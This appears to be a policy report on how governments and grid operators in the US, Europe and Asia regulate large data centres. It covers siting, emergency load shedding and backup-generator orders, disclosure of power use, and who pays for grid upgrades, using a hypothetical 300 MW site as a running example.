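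### Which approach can change where a data centre goes?

Suppose a developer wants to build our 300 MW site beside the largest city in each country, where the grid is under strain. Chinese officials can refuse the site before construction begins. South Korea can withhold development approval until the site passes its assessment. A Japanese network company can offer an earlier connection elsewhere, but the developer may prefer to wait. In Australia, the site could go ahead if its equipment met the access standards and the network had enough capacity.

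China's approach looks the strongest on paper, but it depends on local officials who may want the investment. In Guizhou, the same provincial government that limits energy use is reportedly offering data centres cheap electricity. National approval for the largest projects could reduce this conflict of interest if the NDRC counts data centres as a key field.

South Korea's assessment combines local and national concerns in one decision, which gives officials more discretion but makes the outcome harder for developers to predict. Technical standards are more predictable, because a manufacturer can design a power supply to meet Australia's ride-through limits and an engineer can test whether it does. But data centres that meet the limits could together still need more electricity than the region has, which helps to explain why Australian ministers turned to generation and firm capacity within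 months of the draft.

Japan's method suits AI training better than services that must respond instantly, because a company can train a model far from its users. The method's success depends on how much sooner developers could connect in a welcome zone. If Tokyo had a six-year wait and a northern site could open in two, many developers would probably move without being ordered to, but if the difference were only a year, they might well wait for land near customers and existing fibre-optic cables.

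## Who can cut a data centre's power in an emergency?

A connected data centre can still lose power when the grid runs short of electricity or comes under attack. The grid operator normally decides how much demand to disconnect, and local utilities carry out the disconnection. Governments have further emergency powers for when the operator's ordinary measures may not be enough.

### From the first warning to load shedding

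US grid operators use three levels of energy emergency alert under a NERC standard. At level 1, the operator expects to need every available power station. At level 2, it also calls on customers to reduce demand. At level 3, it is disconnecting firm customers or is about to. The operator can skip levels if conditions worsen quickly.

PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) shows how this works in a shortage of generation:

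1. A day ahead, PJM issues an alert and declares level 1.
2. PJM calls on the customers it pays to cut their demand, appeals to the public to use less electricity, and declares level 2.
3. It uses all the generation that is still available.
4. If the federal government has authorised it, PJM has transmission owners contact data centres and other large customers to move them onto backup generators.
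5. PJM declares level 3 and warns utilities to prepare for load shedding. If the shortage continues, it orders them to disconnect customers.

PJM added the fourth step in January 2026. A data centre on non-firm service could lose its grid power much earlier. In Texas, some sites beside power stations must be able to shut down within 30 minutes of an instruction. PJM warned that levels 2 and 3 can follow quickly once it has used its demand response, so large customers should watch its alerts.

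Some load shedding is automatic because a grid can collapse within seconds. If frequency or voltage falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers.

### Why a large site can be singled out

Who loses power in a shortage depends on where the switches are. Most homes and small businesses share a feeder, a local line that runs from a substation through several streets. To shed load, the utility opens the feeder's switch at the substation, which cuts power to everyone on that line. If the shortage lasts, the utility restores that feeder after a while and disconnects another. Utilities usually try to spare feeders that supply hospitals and other essential services.

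To cut power to a small data centre on a shared feeder, the utility would have to disconnect the neighbours too, unless the data centre has its own remotely controlled switch. If there is a hospital on the same feeder, the data centre may keep its power because of its location.

Our 300 MW site has its own substation and transmission connection. The grid operator can have it disconnected without affecting anyone else, which would reduce demand by as much as cutting off 30 feeders that carry 10 MW each. But the separate connection also makes it easy to leave the site out of rotating cuts, as happened with some Texas industrial sites in 2021, before Senate Bill 6.

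Grid operators still have reason to give notice, because an orderly reduction in load avoids a sudden disturbance to the grid and lets the data centre save its work and start its generators.

### The US Energy Secretary's emergency power

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy intervene directly in how the electricity system operates. The Secretary can use it in wartime, or after determining that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The section also applies in ERCOT's region.

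The Secretary can order temporary connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this as broad discretion over almost any temporary change to the system. However, the list does not mention consumption. An instruction to start a backup generator fits easily under "generation", but one to use less electricity without starting a generator would probably have to rest on "delivery", which makes it easier to challenge.

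The act has no single time limit for these orders. An order that may conflict with environmental law can last up to 90 days and must apply only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency, but the Secretary can renew it for as long as the emergency requires. The Congressional Research Service counted 39 events that led to orders between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of them involving weather. The shortest order it found covered four hours on each of two days. The longest series of orders lasted from June 2017 to March 2019, while a utility in Virginia built a transmission project.

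The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed the Department of Energy's emergency power under section 202(c) in September 2026. It vacated an order requiring a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its planned retirement. The court reasoned that section 202(c) covers only reliability risks that need an immediate response from the department in particular, and that state regulators were the proper bodies to deal with planned retirements. An order covering a few days of extreme weather looks much more likely to pass this test than one meant to make up for years of slow power-station construction.

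### The winter-storm orders of January 2026

On 22 January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators across the country, offering orders that would let them call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. This was a new use of section 202(c), which had mainly been applied to power stations. ERCOT, PJM and Duke Energy, which runs the grid in much of the Carolinas, each applied and received an order the same day.

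| Grid operator | Order in force | Who would instruct the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 24 to 27 January | ERCOT, by email |
| PJM | 26 January to 2 February, after an extension | The site's utility or supplier, working with the transmission owner |
| Duke Energy | 26 January to 3 February, after an extension | Duke Energy |

The dates come from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). The operators feared that extreme cold would push demand to record levels while power stations had trouble getting fuel. In its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), PJM forecast a morning peak of about 147,000 MW, which would have broken its winter record.

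Under all three orders, the operator could call on backup generators only "as a last resort" before declaring a level 3 alert, or during one. Duke Energy's *Request for Emergency Order Pursuant to Section 202(c)* (2026) had asked for wider use of the generators, throughout levels 2 and 3 and in some cases earlier to avoid repeatedly stopping and restarting them. It also warned that Duke might have to disconnect firm customers even if the department granted the request.

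The orders covered generators and batteries at data centres and other large industrial and commercial sites. They exempted equipment that served critical needs at sites such as hospitals, emergency call centres, military sites, water works and gas pipelines. The PJM order, *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026), also exempted "other similar facilities" without defining them, so it is unclear whether a data centre that hosts a hospital's records would qualify.

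### Was the instruction compulsory?

On paper, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026), which covered ERCOT, "requires the operation" of the backup generators, and the orders for PJM and Duke use the same words. In practice, the grid operators depended heavily on customers' cooperation.

ERCOT's version applied to data centres that the department had identified to it. Other customers with at least 1 MW of backup generation could opt in, and had to follow ERCOT's instructions once it confirmed their enrolment. Customers already in certain paid schemes could not take part, which prevented ERCOT from counting the same reduction twice. Utility Dive reported that PJM was working with the department to find data centres that had volunteered to switch to backup power.

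ERCOT also had no plan to enforce an instruction by disconnecting the customer. Its *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026) explains that it would send the instruction only to the customer. The local utility would not have to act, even if the customer ignored the instruction. But enrolment did not protect a site from ordinary load shedding, so a data centre that stayed on the grid might still lose its supply soon afterwards.

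PJM's chain of communication was longer. It would contact the transmission owners, which would work through the local utilities and suppliers, often using the account managers who already dealt with each large customer. PJM would declare level 3 once the transmission owners reported that they had tried to reach the data centres, without waiting for every generator to start.

Most of these generators cannot send electricity to the grid. Under ERCOT's notice, an unapproved generator may not run synchronised with the grid, so the site has to disconnect part of its load from the grid and supply that part itself. If our data centre moved 200 MW of load onto its generators, the grid would have 200 MW more for other customers.

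Unlike Senate Bill 6, the federal order also let backup generators exceed their federal environmental permits while they followed an ERCOT instruction.

### How much backup power is there?

The department said that more than 35 GW of unused backup generation was available nationwide, which would be almost a quarter of PJM's record winter demand. Utility Dive reported that analysts at the research firm Capstone, using federal energy data, thought the true figure was nearer 9 GW. That estimate included generators owned by power companies and some capacity already in demand response schemes.

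Neither number measures how much power an operator could obtain in time to prevent a blackout. In late January, PJM was still trying to find out which customers had backup generators, how they were connected and how quickly they could start. Capstone, which called the orders a "political tactic", also pointed out that operators had no mechanism for dispatching the generators and no new payment to encourage customers to take part.

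That criticism was fair for January, but PJM has since improved the procedure. Its June 2026 application describes formal warnings and instructions under which utilities would help large customers start using their generators within 15 minutes. That is fast enough to help in a developing shortage, if PJM knows whom to contact.

### The air-pollution objection

Many backup generators burn diesel, and their permits restrict how long they can run. Duke Energy expected that longer use could breach limits on nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds. According to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*, dirtier models without modern controls can run only in emergencies, for up to 500 hours.

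Environmental groups were concerned about the allowance for diesel generators. Wright had little patience with this objection, saying in December, "Emissions rules or whatever … people, come on," as Wittenberg (2026) reports in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*. The orders still required sites to monitor and report their emissions as far as feasible, and to buy any offsets they owed. On 4 February, the department granted requests for rehearing, and under its later orders the emissions and running hours do not count towards limits based on a rolling average.

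Keeping homes heated in dangerous cold justifies a few hours of exhaust from diesel generators. Pollution is a more serious objection if operators run the generators often, especially in summer, when nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds react in sunlight to form ozone. Data centres also tend to cluster, so one instruction could start hundreds of engines in the same few suburbs.

### Did anyone use the power?

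PJM said in its review of the storm that it "did not need to implement the order", according to the Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026). Temperatures were warmer than forecast, and closed schools and offices reduced demand. Demand peaked at 140,049 MW on 29 January, and PJM had enough generation to cover this, its reserves and its exports, according to PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026).

The evidence from Florida is less clear. Three utilities there received their own orders on 31 January. The American Public Power Association writes that backup generation "was used" while these orders were in force, but this does not establish that any of it was at a data centre. The Congressional Research Service concluded in October that it was unclear how much backup generators had run in emergencies.

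The orders soon became a regular precaution. In May, PJM asked for one because of unusual heat while power stations and lines were out of service for maintenance. It expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026). Seven more orders covered backup generators in the summer, and PJM received another for 13 to 16 October.

*Order No. 202-26-43* (2026), which the department issued to Duke in September, "authorizes" the operation of backup generators, whereas the January order required it. The September order still directs the generators' owners to comply, so it is unclear how free they are to refuse. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in much of PJM's territory, describes PJM's summer authority as a power to have transmission owners "curtail supply" to large loads with backup generation. That is closer to cutting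 off a customer's grid power than to asking the customer to run its generators.

Frequent use could weaken the legal case for these orders. Under the department's 1981 rules, a utility may rely on emergency help during an unexpected shortage but must solve long-term problems itself. If PJM needs an order in every heatwave because data centres have grown faster than generation, an opponent could argue that the shortage is no longer unexpected. The September court ruling would support that argument, although the immediate danger of a blackout would still favour the department.

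### Attacks on the grid

Congress added a separate power, section 215A of the Federal Power Act, in 2015. It covers a "grid security emergency", which means the occurrence or imminent danger of a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a severe solar storm or a physical attack that seriously threatens the reliability of critical parts of the grid. It does not cover a heatwave or a shortage of power stations.

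The President must first identify the emergency in writing. The Secretary of Energy can then order, without notice or a hearing, whatever emergency measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but the President must make a new written determination each time.

These orders can apply to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, which could well include our 300 MW site. For example, if attackers disabled several substations in northern Virginia, the Secretary might order nearby data centres to stay off the grid until engineers had restored supply to hospitals and military bases. Section 215A supports such an order better than section 202(c) does, because it refers to emergency measures in general and not only to supplying electricity. But it is unsuitable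 for routine control of demand because it requires a presidential determination and has a short time limit.

### Emergency powers in Europe and Asia

Other jurisdictions also separate the operator's power to disconnect customers quickly from the government's power to ration electricity over weeks or months.

| Power | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU network code on emergency and restoration | Disconnection is necessary to stop a grid emergency from spreading or getting worse | No fixed limit |
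| Germany's Energy Security Act | The energy supply is disrupted or in immediate danger, and market measures cannot fix this in time | The upper house must consent to ordinances that last more than six months |
| Britain's Energy Act 1976 (reserve powers) | The government formally declares an actual or threatened emergency in fuel or electricity supplies | Parliament must approve the declaration for it to continue |
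| Japan's Electricity Business Act | A shortage threatens the economy or daily life | Set in each order |
| China's rules on "orderly" electricity use | Demand exceeds supply, or officials expect it to | No fixed limit |

The EU code dates from 2017 and applies directly in every member state. Each transmission operator must prepare a defence plan that includes automatic disconnection when frequency falls and a procedure for manual disconnection. The operator can disconnect demand itself or tell local network companies how much to shed. The plan also lists high-priority users and the terms for disconnecting them. A separate 2019 EU regulation allows governments to use forced disconnection only as a last resort, after market measures. Governments must also name the kinds of customer that get special protection, so a data centre's position in the order of cuts depends partly on national policy.

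Germany can go further in a prolonged crisis. Once the federal government declares that the energy supply is in danger, the Federal Network Agency, which normally regulates the networks, can become the "federal load distributor". It can then allocate electricity among consumers, restrict how they use it or cut them off. Because these powers exist to meet vital needs, the agency could put a data centre that runs payment systems ahead of one that trains a commercial AI model, a judgement that operators have no time to make during ordinary load shedding.

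Britain's Energy Act 1976 lets ministers regulate or prohibit the use of electricity. In early 1974, the government used the act's predecessor to impose the three-day week in response to a coal dispute, limiting most commercial users to three days of electricity a week. For shorter emergencies, the Electricity Supply Emergency Code sets out rota disconnections, in which groups of customers lose power in turn for about three hours. Some essential sites can apply for protection, but they generally need a dedicated supply, because the network company cannot keep one building on a shared feeder connected while it cuts off the rest.

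Japan used both methods after the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut down nuclear and other power stations. The utility TEPCO first imposed rolling blackouts by area, which disrupted trains, factories and homes. For the summer, the government instead ordered customers in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions with contracts of at least 500 kW to limit their peak use to 15% below the previous year's level. The limit applied from 1 July, during the day and early evening on weekdays. The government relaxed the target for some users that could not easily reduce demand, including data centres, and ended the restrictions in September, earlier than planned. A company that deliberately exceeded its limit risked a fine of up to 1 million yen, which would be trivial for the owner of a large AI site today.

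Chinese local governments prepare lists of customers that must reduce their use in a shortage, and the grid companies carry out the cuts. The plans generally protect homes and essential services, and make industry bear most of the reduction. In August 2022, a heatwave and drought hit Sichuan, a province that gets most of its electricity from hydropower. Officials ordered industrial users in 19 of its 21 cities and prefectures to stop production from 15 to 20 August, then extended the order to 25 August. It covered even companies that the province normally protected. A data centre's treatment in a similar crisis would depend on how the local plan classified it.

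### When the grid supply stops but the computers do not

Most of these powers control how much electricity a data centre takes from the grid, but do not necessarily stop its computers. If backup generators can supply all of a site's 300 MW load, its users may notice nothing. If the generators can supply only 200 MW, the owner has to shut down a third of the load, but can choose which computing jobs to pause.

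Fuel limits how long our site could run on diesel generators. If a generator burns about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, the site would need roughly 80,000 litres an hour, or more than 50 tanker deliveries a day. A disconnection of a few hours might therefore not affect computing, but one lasting a week could force the site to shut down, especially if ice had closed the roads. A site with its own gas-fired power station and a secure pipeline could run for much longer.

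Section 202(c) orders for backup generators are designed to keep the computers running. They relieve the grid by moving the data centre to backup power, and the exemption from permit limits makes it easier for the site to keep operating. An official who wanted to stop the computing would also need authority over the generators or the equipment inside the building.

Japan's order limited the electricity that customers took from the utilities, so companies with their own generators could keep working. But Sichuan ordered factories to halt production and let them use power only for safety. An order like Sichuan's, if applied to a data centre, would stop the computing even if the site had plenty of diesel.

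## What must a data centre disclose about its power use and its purpose?

The grid operator PJM was still trying to find out which large customers had backup generators when the January 2026 storm reached its region. Utilities, regulators and statistical agencies each collect some information about data centres, but what they can demand depends on the law they act under. The table divides this information into four kinds.

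| Kind of information | Examples | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | Peak demand, hourly forecasts, behaviour during faults | Grid operators and network companies, usually as a condition of service |
| Commercial | Owner, tenant, financial backing, duplicate requests | Utilities and regulators that screen connection requests, as in Texas |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, efficiency, waste heat | EU member states and the European Commission; Chinese officials who review energy use |
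| Computational | Chips, server capacity, share of AI work, training or inference | No one body; a few electricity rules require parts of it |

### The European database

Article 12 of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make data centres publish information about their energy performance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. It covers any data centre whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW, far below our site's 300 MW. The operator must report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. If several companies run data centres on one campus, each files its own report.

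EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's European association, lists seven disclosure items that describe the site and 18 on energy and sustainability, including total energy use, water, reused heat and renewable power. Operators must measure the energy from backup generators separately.

Another two items cover computing capacity. The operator adds up the capacity of its storage drives and, separately, its servers' scores on a standard performance test, which it can look up by the part number of each server's central processor. The regulation gives no similar method for the specialised chips that do most AI computing, so the server total may badly understate the capacity of an AI site.

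The last four items cover data traffic. They could offer a weak clue to a site's purpose, because a data centre that trains models may send out far less data per unit of electricity than one that streams video. But the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft revision from March, would drop them. It explains that some operators struggled to report traffic and that the EU's planned sustainability label would not use the figures.

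### What the public can see

The Commission can see every report, and each member state can see those from its own territory. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The largest size category is "more than 10 MW", so our site would fall in the same category as one 25 times smaller.

The regulation also classes all information about individual sites as commercially confidential, which is meant to shield it from freedom-of-information requests. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced this clause to near-identical proposals from Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope. Ten legal scholars told them the clause could breach EU transparency rules. Several pointed to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part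 of its proposal. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause, according to Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

The Commission has instead proposed to publish a label for each site. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), also from March, list what it would show:

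- the site's name, operator, region, size category and opening date
- grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency
- the share of its energy that comes from renewable sources
- whether it supports the grid, for example by moving demand away from peak hours
- whether it is ready to supply waste heat to others

Everything else would stay confidential. Operators would also report their location less precisely, by statistical region instead of municipality. Sites that exclusively support defence or civil protection would not have to report at all.

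The Commission put forward its final version on 21 September 2026. Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters expects the first labels by 15 August 2027 (*Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026).

The efficiency grade compares a site's total energy use with that of its computing equipment, so a data centre full of idle servers could still get an A. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the March draft for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment. The Commission would consider adding equipment efficiency, and having the data independently audited, in a review due by the end of 2028.

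### How many operators comply?

Schmidt and Joyner found that only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by April 2026, which implies that nearly 1,400 had not. The Commission considered only 80% of the data it received to be accurate and reliable. Ireland, where data centres have a large effect on the grid, missed the first two reporting rounds, according to The Journal.

People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if it published data on each site. That could happen, but most operators have not reported even though they were promised secrecy. Better enforcement would probably raise compliance more than confidentiality has. The directive leaves penalties to member states, so the consequences of not reporting vary across the EU.

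Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a lower threshold of 300 kW and created a national register that also supplies data to the European database. As passed, the act allowed fines of up to €100,000. If electricity cost €80 per MWh, our site would spend that much on power in just over four hours. A large AI company could easily ignore a fine of this size, though it might worry the owner of a small data centre.

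### PJM's register of large loads

In the US, FERC accepted PJM's plan for a register of large loads on 9 October 2026, according to the Troutman Energy Report. FERC rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan in the same order.

The register covers sites with a combined peak demand of at least 50 MW. It includes existing data centres and those beside power plants, both of which fall outside the definition FERC suggested in June. PJM counts affiliated facilities within a mile of each other as one site, to stop companies from splitting a large site into smaller ones. Four 15 MW data centres owned by one company and built that close together would therefore count as a single 60 MW load, while two neighbouring 40 MW data centres with unrelated owners would not be listed.

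PJM's August filing (2026) lists what the register would contain. Most of the information is electrical, such as peak demand, connection points, the start date of each block of demand and the specifications for live measurements. The register would also record backup generators, with their fuel and permit limits. Contracts between the data centre and its supplier add some commercial detail.

The filing makes the electricity supplier initially responsible for reporting this information. PJM can get more from the local utility and the transmission owner, and may also consult the data centre. State regulators, utilities, suppliers, FERC and PJM's market monitor can use the register, subject to confidentiality rules. PJM would publish only aggregate figures.

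PJM had planned to use the register to work out how much new demand lacked matching generation and could face early curtailment. That plan was rejected, so the register is mainly useful for forecasting, planning and helping states decide which customers should pay for new capacity. The US Department of Energy told FERC that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or disappear could also help assign the cost of new power stations to the customers responsible (reported in Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

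PJM tries to separate serious projects from speculative ones in its forecasts. In a draft form, PJM (2025) asks utilities what financial commitments customers have made, such as "take or pay" contracts, which charge customers for a minimum amount of electricity even if they use less.

None of the listed fields covers chips or workloads, but the register includes a "description" of each large load, and PJM can add further details through its manuals. PJM could plausibly ask whether a site trains AI models, because training can cause unusual swings in demand. Asking which models it trains would be much harder to justify as part of running a grid.

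### Federal surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles US energy statistics, can require large data centres to provide information directly rather than through their suppliers. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 gives it this power over anyone engaged in "major energy consumption", which clearly includes a 300 MW data centre. In 2026 the EIA began with a voluntary pilot survey of data-centre companies in Texas, Virginia and Washington state. A voluntary survey can test whether the questions work, but the companies least willing to disclose information can decline to answer.

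The EIA had already tried a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use, for which it obtained emergency clearance in January 2024. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public consultation. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had received.

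The dispute was mainly about procedure, so it does not prevent the EIA from running a compulsory survey of data centres after a proper consultation. The survey could ask about servers as well as electricity, but the agency would have to explain how each question would help it understand energy use.

### Does any electricity rule require a site to disclose its workload?

Several electricity regulations require a data centre to disclose what its computers are used for, although most require only a broad category.

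| Rule | What it requires the site to reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's competition for power | Whether at least 10% of its electricity is for AI | In force |
| Quebec's authorisation of large projects | Whether it will mine cryptocurrency, which has a much lower threshold | In force |
| Texas's register of cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW | That it mines cryptocurrency | In force |
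| NERC's CLO-001 standard | The expected uses or behaviour of its computing equipment | Needs FERC's approval |
| Discounts in three Chinese provinces | Whether its chips are Chinese | Reported; applies only to sites that want the discount |

British Columbia is the clearest exception for AI, but its test puts a data centre at 11% in the same category as one at 100% and does not distinguish training from inference.

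NERC's standard would probably go further on that point, since NERC already distinguished training from inference in its May alert. On 21 October, NERC asked FERC to approve the registration categories that NERC needs to apply the standard to data centres.

Commercial rules can also reveal something about a site's workload. If Ofgem's proposed customer test showed that a site's tenant was a leading AI developer, network companies could reasonably guess the site's purpose. The Texas audit did not ask about tenants, so it might identify only a property company.

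None of these rules seems to require a data centre to report which AI models it trains, how much computing each one takes, which customers use its chips, or each switch from one kind of AI work to another. NERC's standard comes closest, but it requires updates only every 13 months, so a company could start and finish a training run between updates.

### Secrecy and security

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. If competitors knew when each block of a site's demand was due to start, they could estimate when new AI capacity would open. Hourly consumption might show when a large training run began or failed. A public list of connection points and backup fuel supplies would also help anyone planning to attack a data centre or the grid.

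Regulators can collect information without publishing it, as PJM, Texas and the EU all do to some extent, so a general appeal to confidentiality is a weak reason for refusing to tell a regulator anything. The objection is stronger when many organisations can see the data. PJM's register is open to regulators in 13 states and to many utilities and suppliers, and a leak from any of them could expose a customer's data.

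Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check official claims. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies AI's environmental footprint at VU Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that public information was "extremely limited". Kristina Irion, an information-law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. This approach seems better than the EU's blanket rule. A competitor can learn little about a site's AI models from its annual water use, but that figure matters a great deal to a town with a water shortage. Hourly electricity data is much more sensitive and less useful to residents.

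Collecting data in confidence can also limit what governments do with it. US law lets agencies collect answers under a pledge to use them only for statistics. If the EIA surveyed data centres on those terms, companies might answer more candidly, but another agency could not use a site's answers to enforce a rule against it.

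## Who pays for the grid upgrades a data centre needs?

The main dispute over connection costs is about network upgrades beyond a data centre's own link to the grid, because these become part of a system that everyone uses. Regulators can charge the customer whose connection made them necessary, or spread the cost over all users through ordinary grid charges.

### Charging one customer or everyone

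Under what is often called "but for" cost allocation, engineers work out which equipment the grid would not need but for the new customer, and the customer pays for it. For more than twenty years, FERC has required grid operators to charge new power stations this way. The method gives developers a reason to build where the grid has spare capacity.

However, the bill can depend heavily on technical assumptions. In a March 2026 statement published by FERC, commissioners described a 125 MW solar and battery plant whose connection cost changed by more than $70 million depending on which of two methods PJM used to model the flow of power. Upgrades also come in large pieces, so if a 300 MW data centre has to pay for a line that can carry 1,000 MW, later customers may use the other 700 MW for free. The commissioners preferred the Southwest Power Pool's new approach of offering power stations a fixed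 connection fee at locations it has already planned for.

When regulators spread the cost instead, it goes into the transmission rate. Utilities and suppliers pay that rate, usually based on their customers' use at peak demand, and pass it on in bills. This is simpler, and it reflects how a new line can benefit many users. But households help pay for equipment they might never have needed, and the developer has little reason to avoid an expensive location. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients in August 2026 that residential and other customers in Pennsylvania were sharing transmission costs driven by data centres, Utility Dive reported.

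Spreading the cost can still be fair if the data centre opens on time and pays its share for decades. But the utility has to build the upgrade first. If the data centre never arrives, or uses much less power than it reserved, the utility has to recover the shortfall from its other customers. Even a successful project can raise their bills for a few years if the new line is finished before the servers are running.

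### A worked example

Suppose our 300 MW site needs $360 million of network upgrades. The utility recovers this over 12 years by charging $100,000 a year for each megawatt, which brings in $30 million a year if the site uses all the capacity it reserved. For simplicity, these figures exclude interest, maintenance and the lower charges that usually apply while a site builds up to full demand.

Three terms modelled on those of AEP Ohio, a large utility, now also apply. The site must pay for at least 255 MW, or 85% of its reserved capacity, which comes to $25.5 million a year. It can leave after nine years if it pays an exit fee of three years' minimum charges, or $76.5 million. If the developer cancels before the site opens, it must repay the full construction cost.

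| What happens | Cost to other customers without these terms | Cost with them |
|---|---|---|
| The site uses 300 MW for 12 years | Nothing | Nothing |
| The site uses only 100 MW for 12 years | $240 million | $54 million |
| The site uses 300 MW but leaves after nine years | $90 million | $13.5 million |
| The site never opens | $360 million | Nothing, if the developer can pay |

The terms remove most, but not all, of the risk. A site that uses 100 MW still leaves other customers to pay $54 million, because the minimum charge is only 85%. A promise to repay $360 million is worth little if the company has no assets, so utilities also ask for collateral. AEP Ohio asks for half of the minimum charges over the whole contract, which would be $153 million here. If the developer went bankrupt after the upgrade was built and the utility could recover only the collateral, other customers would have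 to pay the remaining $207 million.

The example's 12-year recovery period is also optimistic, because utilities usually recover the cost of a transmission line over several decades. If the utility spread the $360 million evenly over 40 years, the site would have paid only $108 million by the end of a 12-year contract. If the site then closed, other customers would have to cover the remaining $252 million, although they or a new data centre might get some use from the line.

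### AEP Ohio's data-centre tariff

US states decide how to divide transmission charges among retail customers, and many now do this through special tariffs for large loads. AEP Ohio's tariff is among the strictest, and its effects are the best documented. In March 2023 the utility stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio while it studied about 30,000 MW of requests. It proposed the tariff in May 2024.

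Two groups then offered rival settlements to the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO). Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a manufacturers' group backed one. AEP Ohio, the regulator's own staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed the other. The regulator adopted the second settlement in July 2025 (PUCO, 2025) and also ordered AEP Ohio to end the moratorium.

The tariff applies to new data centres of at least 25 MW. Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff* notes that the previous minimum charge was 65% of reserved capacity. Contracts now run for eight years after a build-up period of up to four years. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a customer can pay the exit fee only after the fifth of those eight years. The contract then has three years left, so leaving costs about as much as staying connected and using no electricity.

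A customer that needs less power than it expected can also ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, provided the new customer meets the same financial terms. Neither company may profit from the transfer, which prevents a developer from reserving capacity in order to sell it.

The queue shrank at each step, as the table shows.

| Stage | Data-centre demand |
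|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff, according to AEP Ohio | More than 30,000 MW |
| Developers paid for a formal study | 13,023 MW at 36 sites |
| Developers signed contracts by February 2026 | 5,642 MW |

The last two figures come from New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. AEP Ohio says they prove that the tariff filtered out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association replies that AEP only claimed the 30,000 MW to the media and never used it as a planning forecast, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

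If the association is right, the first drop is weak evidence that the tariff deterred developers. The second is stronger evidence, because those developers controlled a site and had paid between $10,000 and $100,000 for a study. More than half of that demand disappeared after they saw the connection plan and the full financial terms. Some may have left because of the connection date or because they found a better site, but the tariff very probably deterred many of them.

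AEP Ohio's tariff exempts customers who signed contracts before it took effect, unless they expand by more than 25 MW. Those contracts cover 12,219 MW, about two-thirds of the almost 18,000 MW now under contract. That total is far above the utility's recent peak demand of 8,000 to 10,500 MW.

Ohio's regulator has continued to add conditions for data centres. In April 2026 it let AEP Ohio set a minimum monthly customer charge for new ones, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). In August it ordered data centres to tell the utility before they increase their demand. The order is meant to protect other large customers from higher rates, according to the Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026).

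### Is it fair to charge data centres differently?

The manufacturers challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that a utility should not be able to single out one industry and asking which type of business would be next. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), by the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls for the court to overturn the tariff. It argues that Ohio should design rates to attract large, flexible customers and that the current terms penalise them.

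The regulator answered that data centres bring "a different type of risk, as well as an increased amount of risk", according to its order, as quoted by EPRI, an electricity research institute. It found that some of these risks affect the whole industry at once. For example, if demand for AI computing fell sharply, many data centres in central Ohio might cut their use together, whereas a steelworks and a car factory would be less likely to fail in the same year. This is a reasonable basis for a separate class, though a new 300 MW factory that failed would leave its neighbours with a similar bill.

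A state can avoid the argument by defining the customer class by size and pattern of use. In 2025 Dominion proposed a class in Virginia for customers that draw at least 25 MW and use it fairly constantly, with a 14-year minimum contract and an exit fee. Most of these customers would be data centres, but a factory with the same demand would face the same terms.

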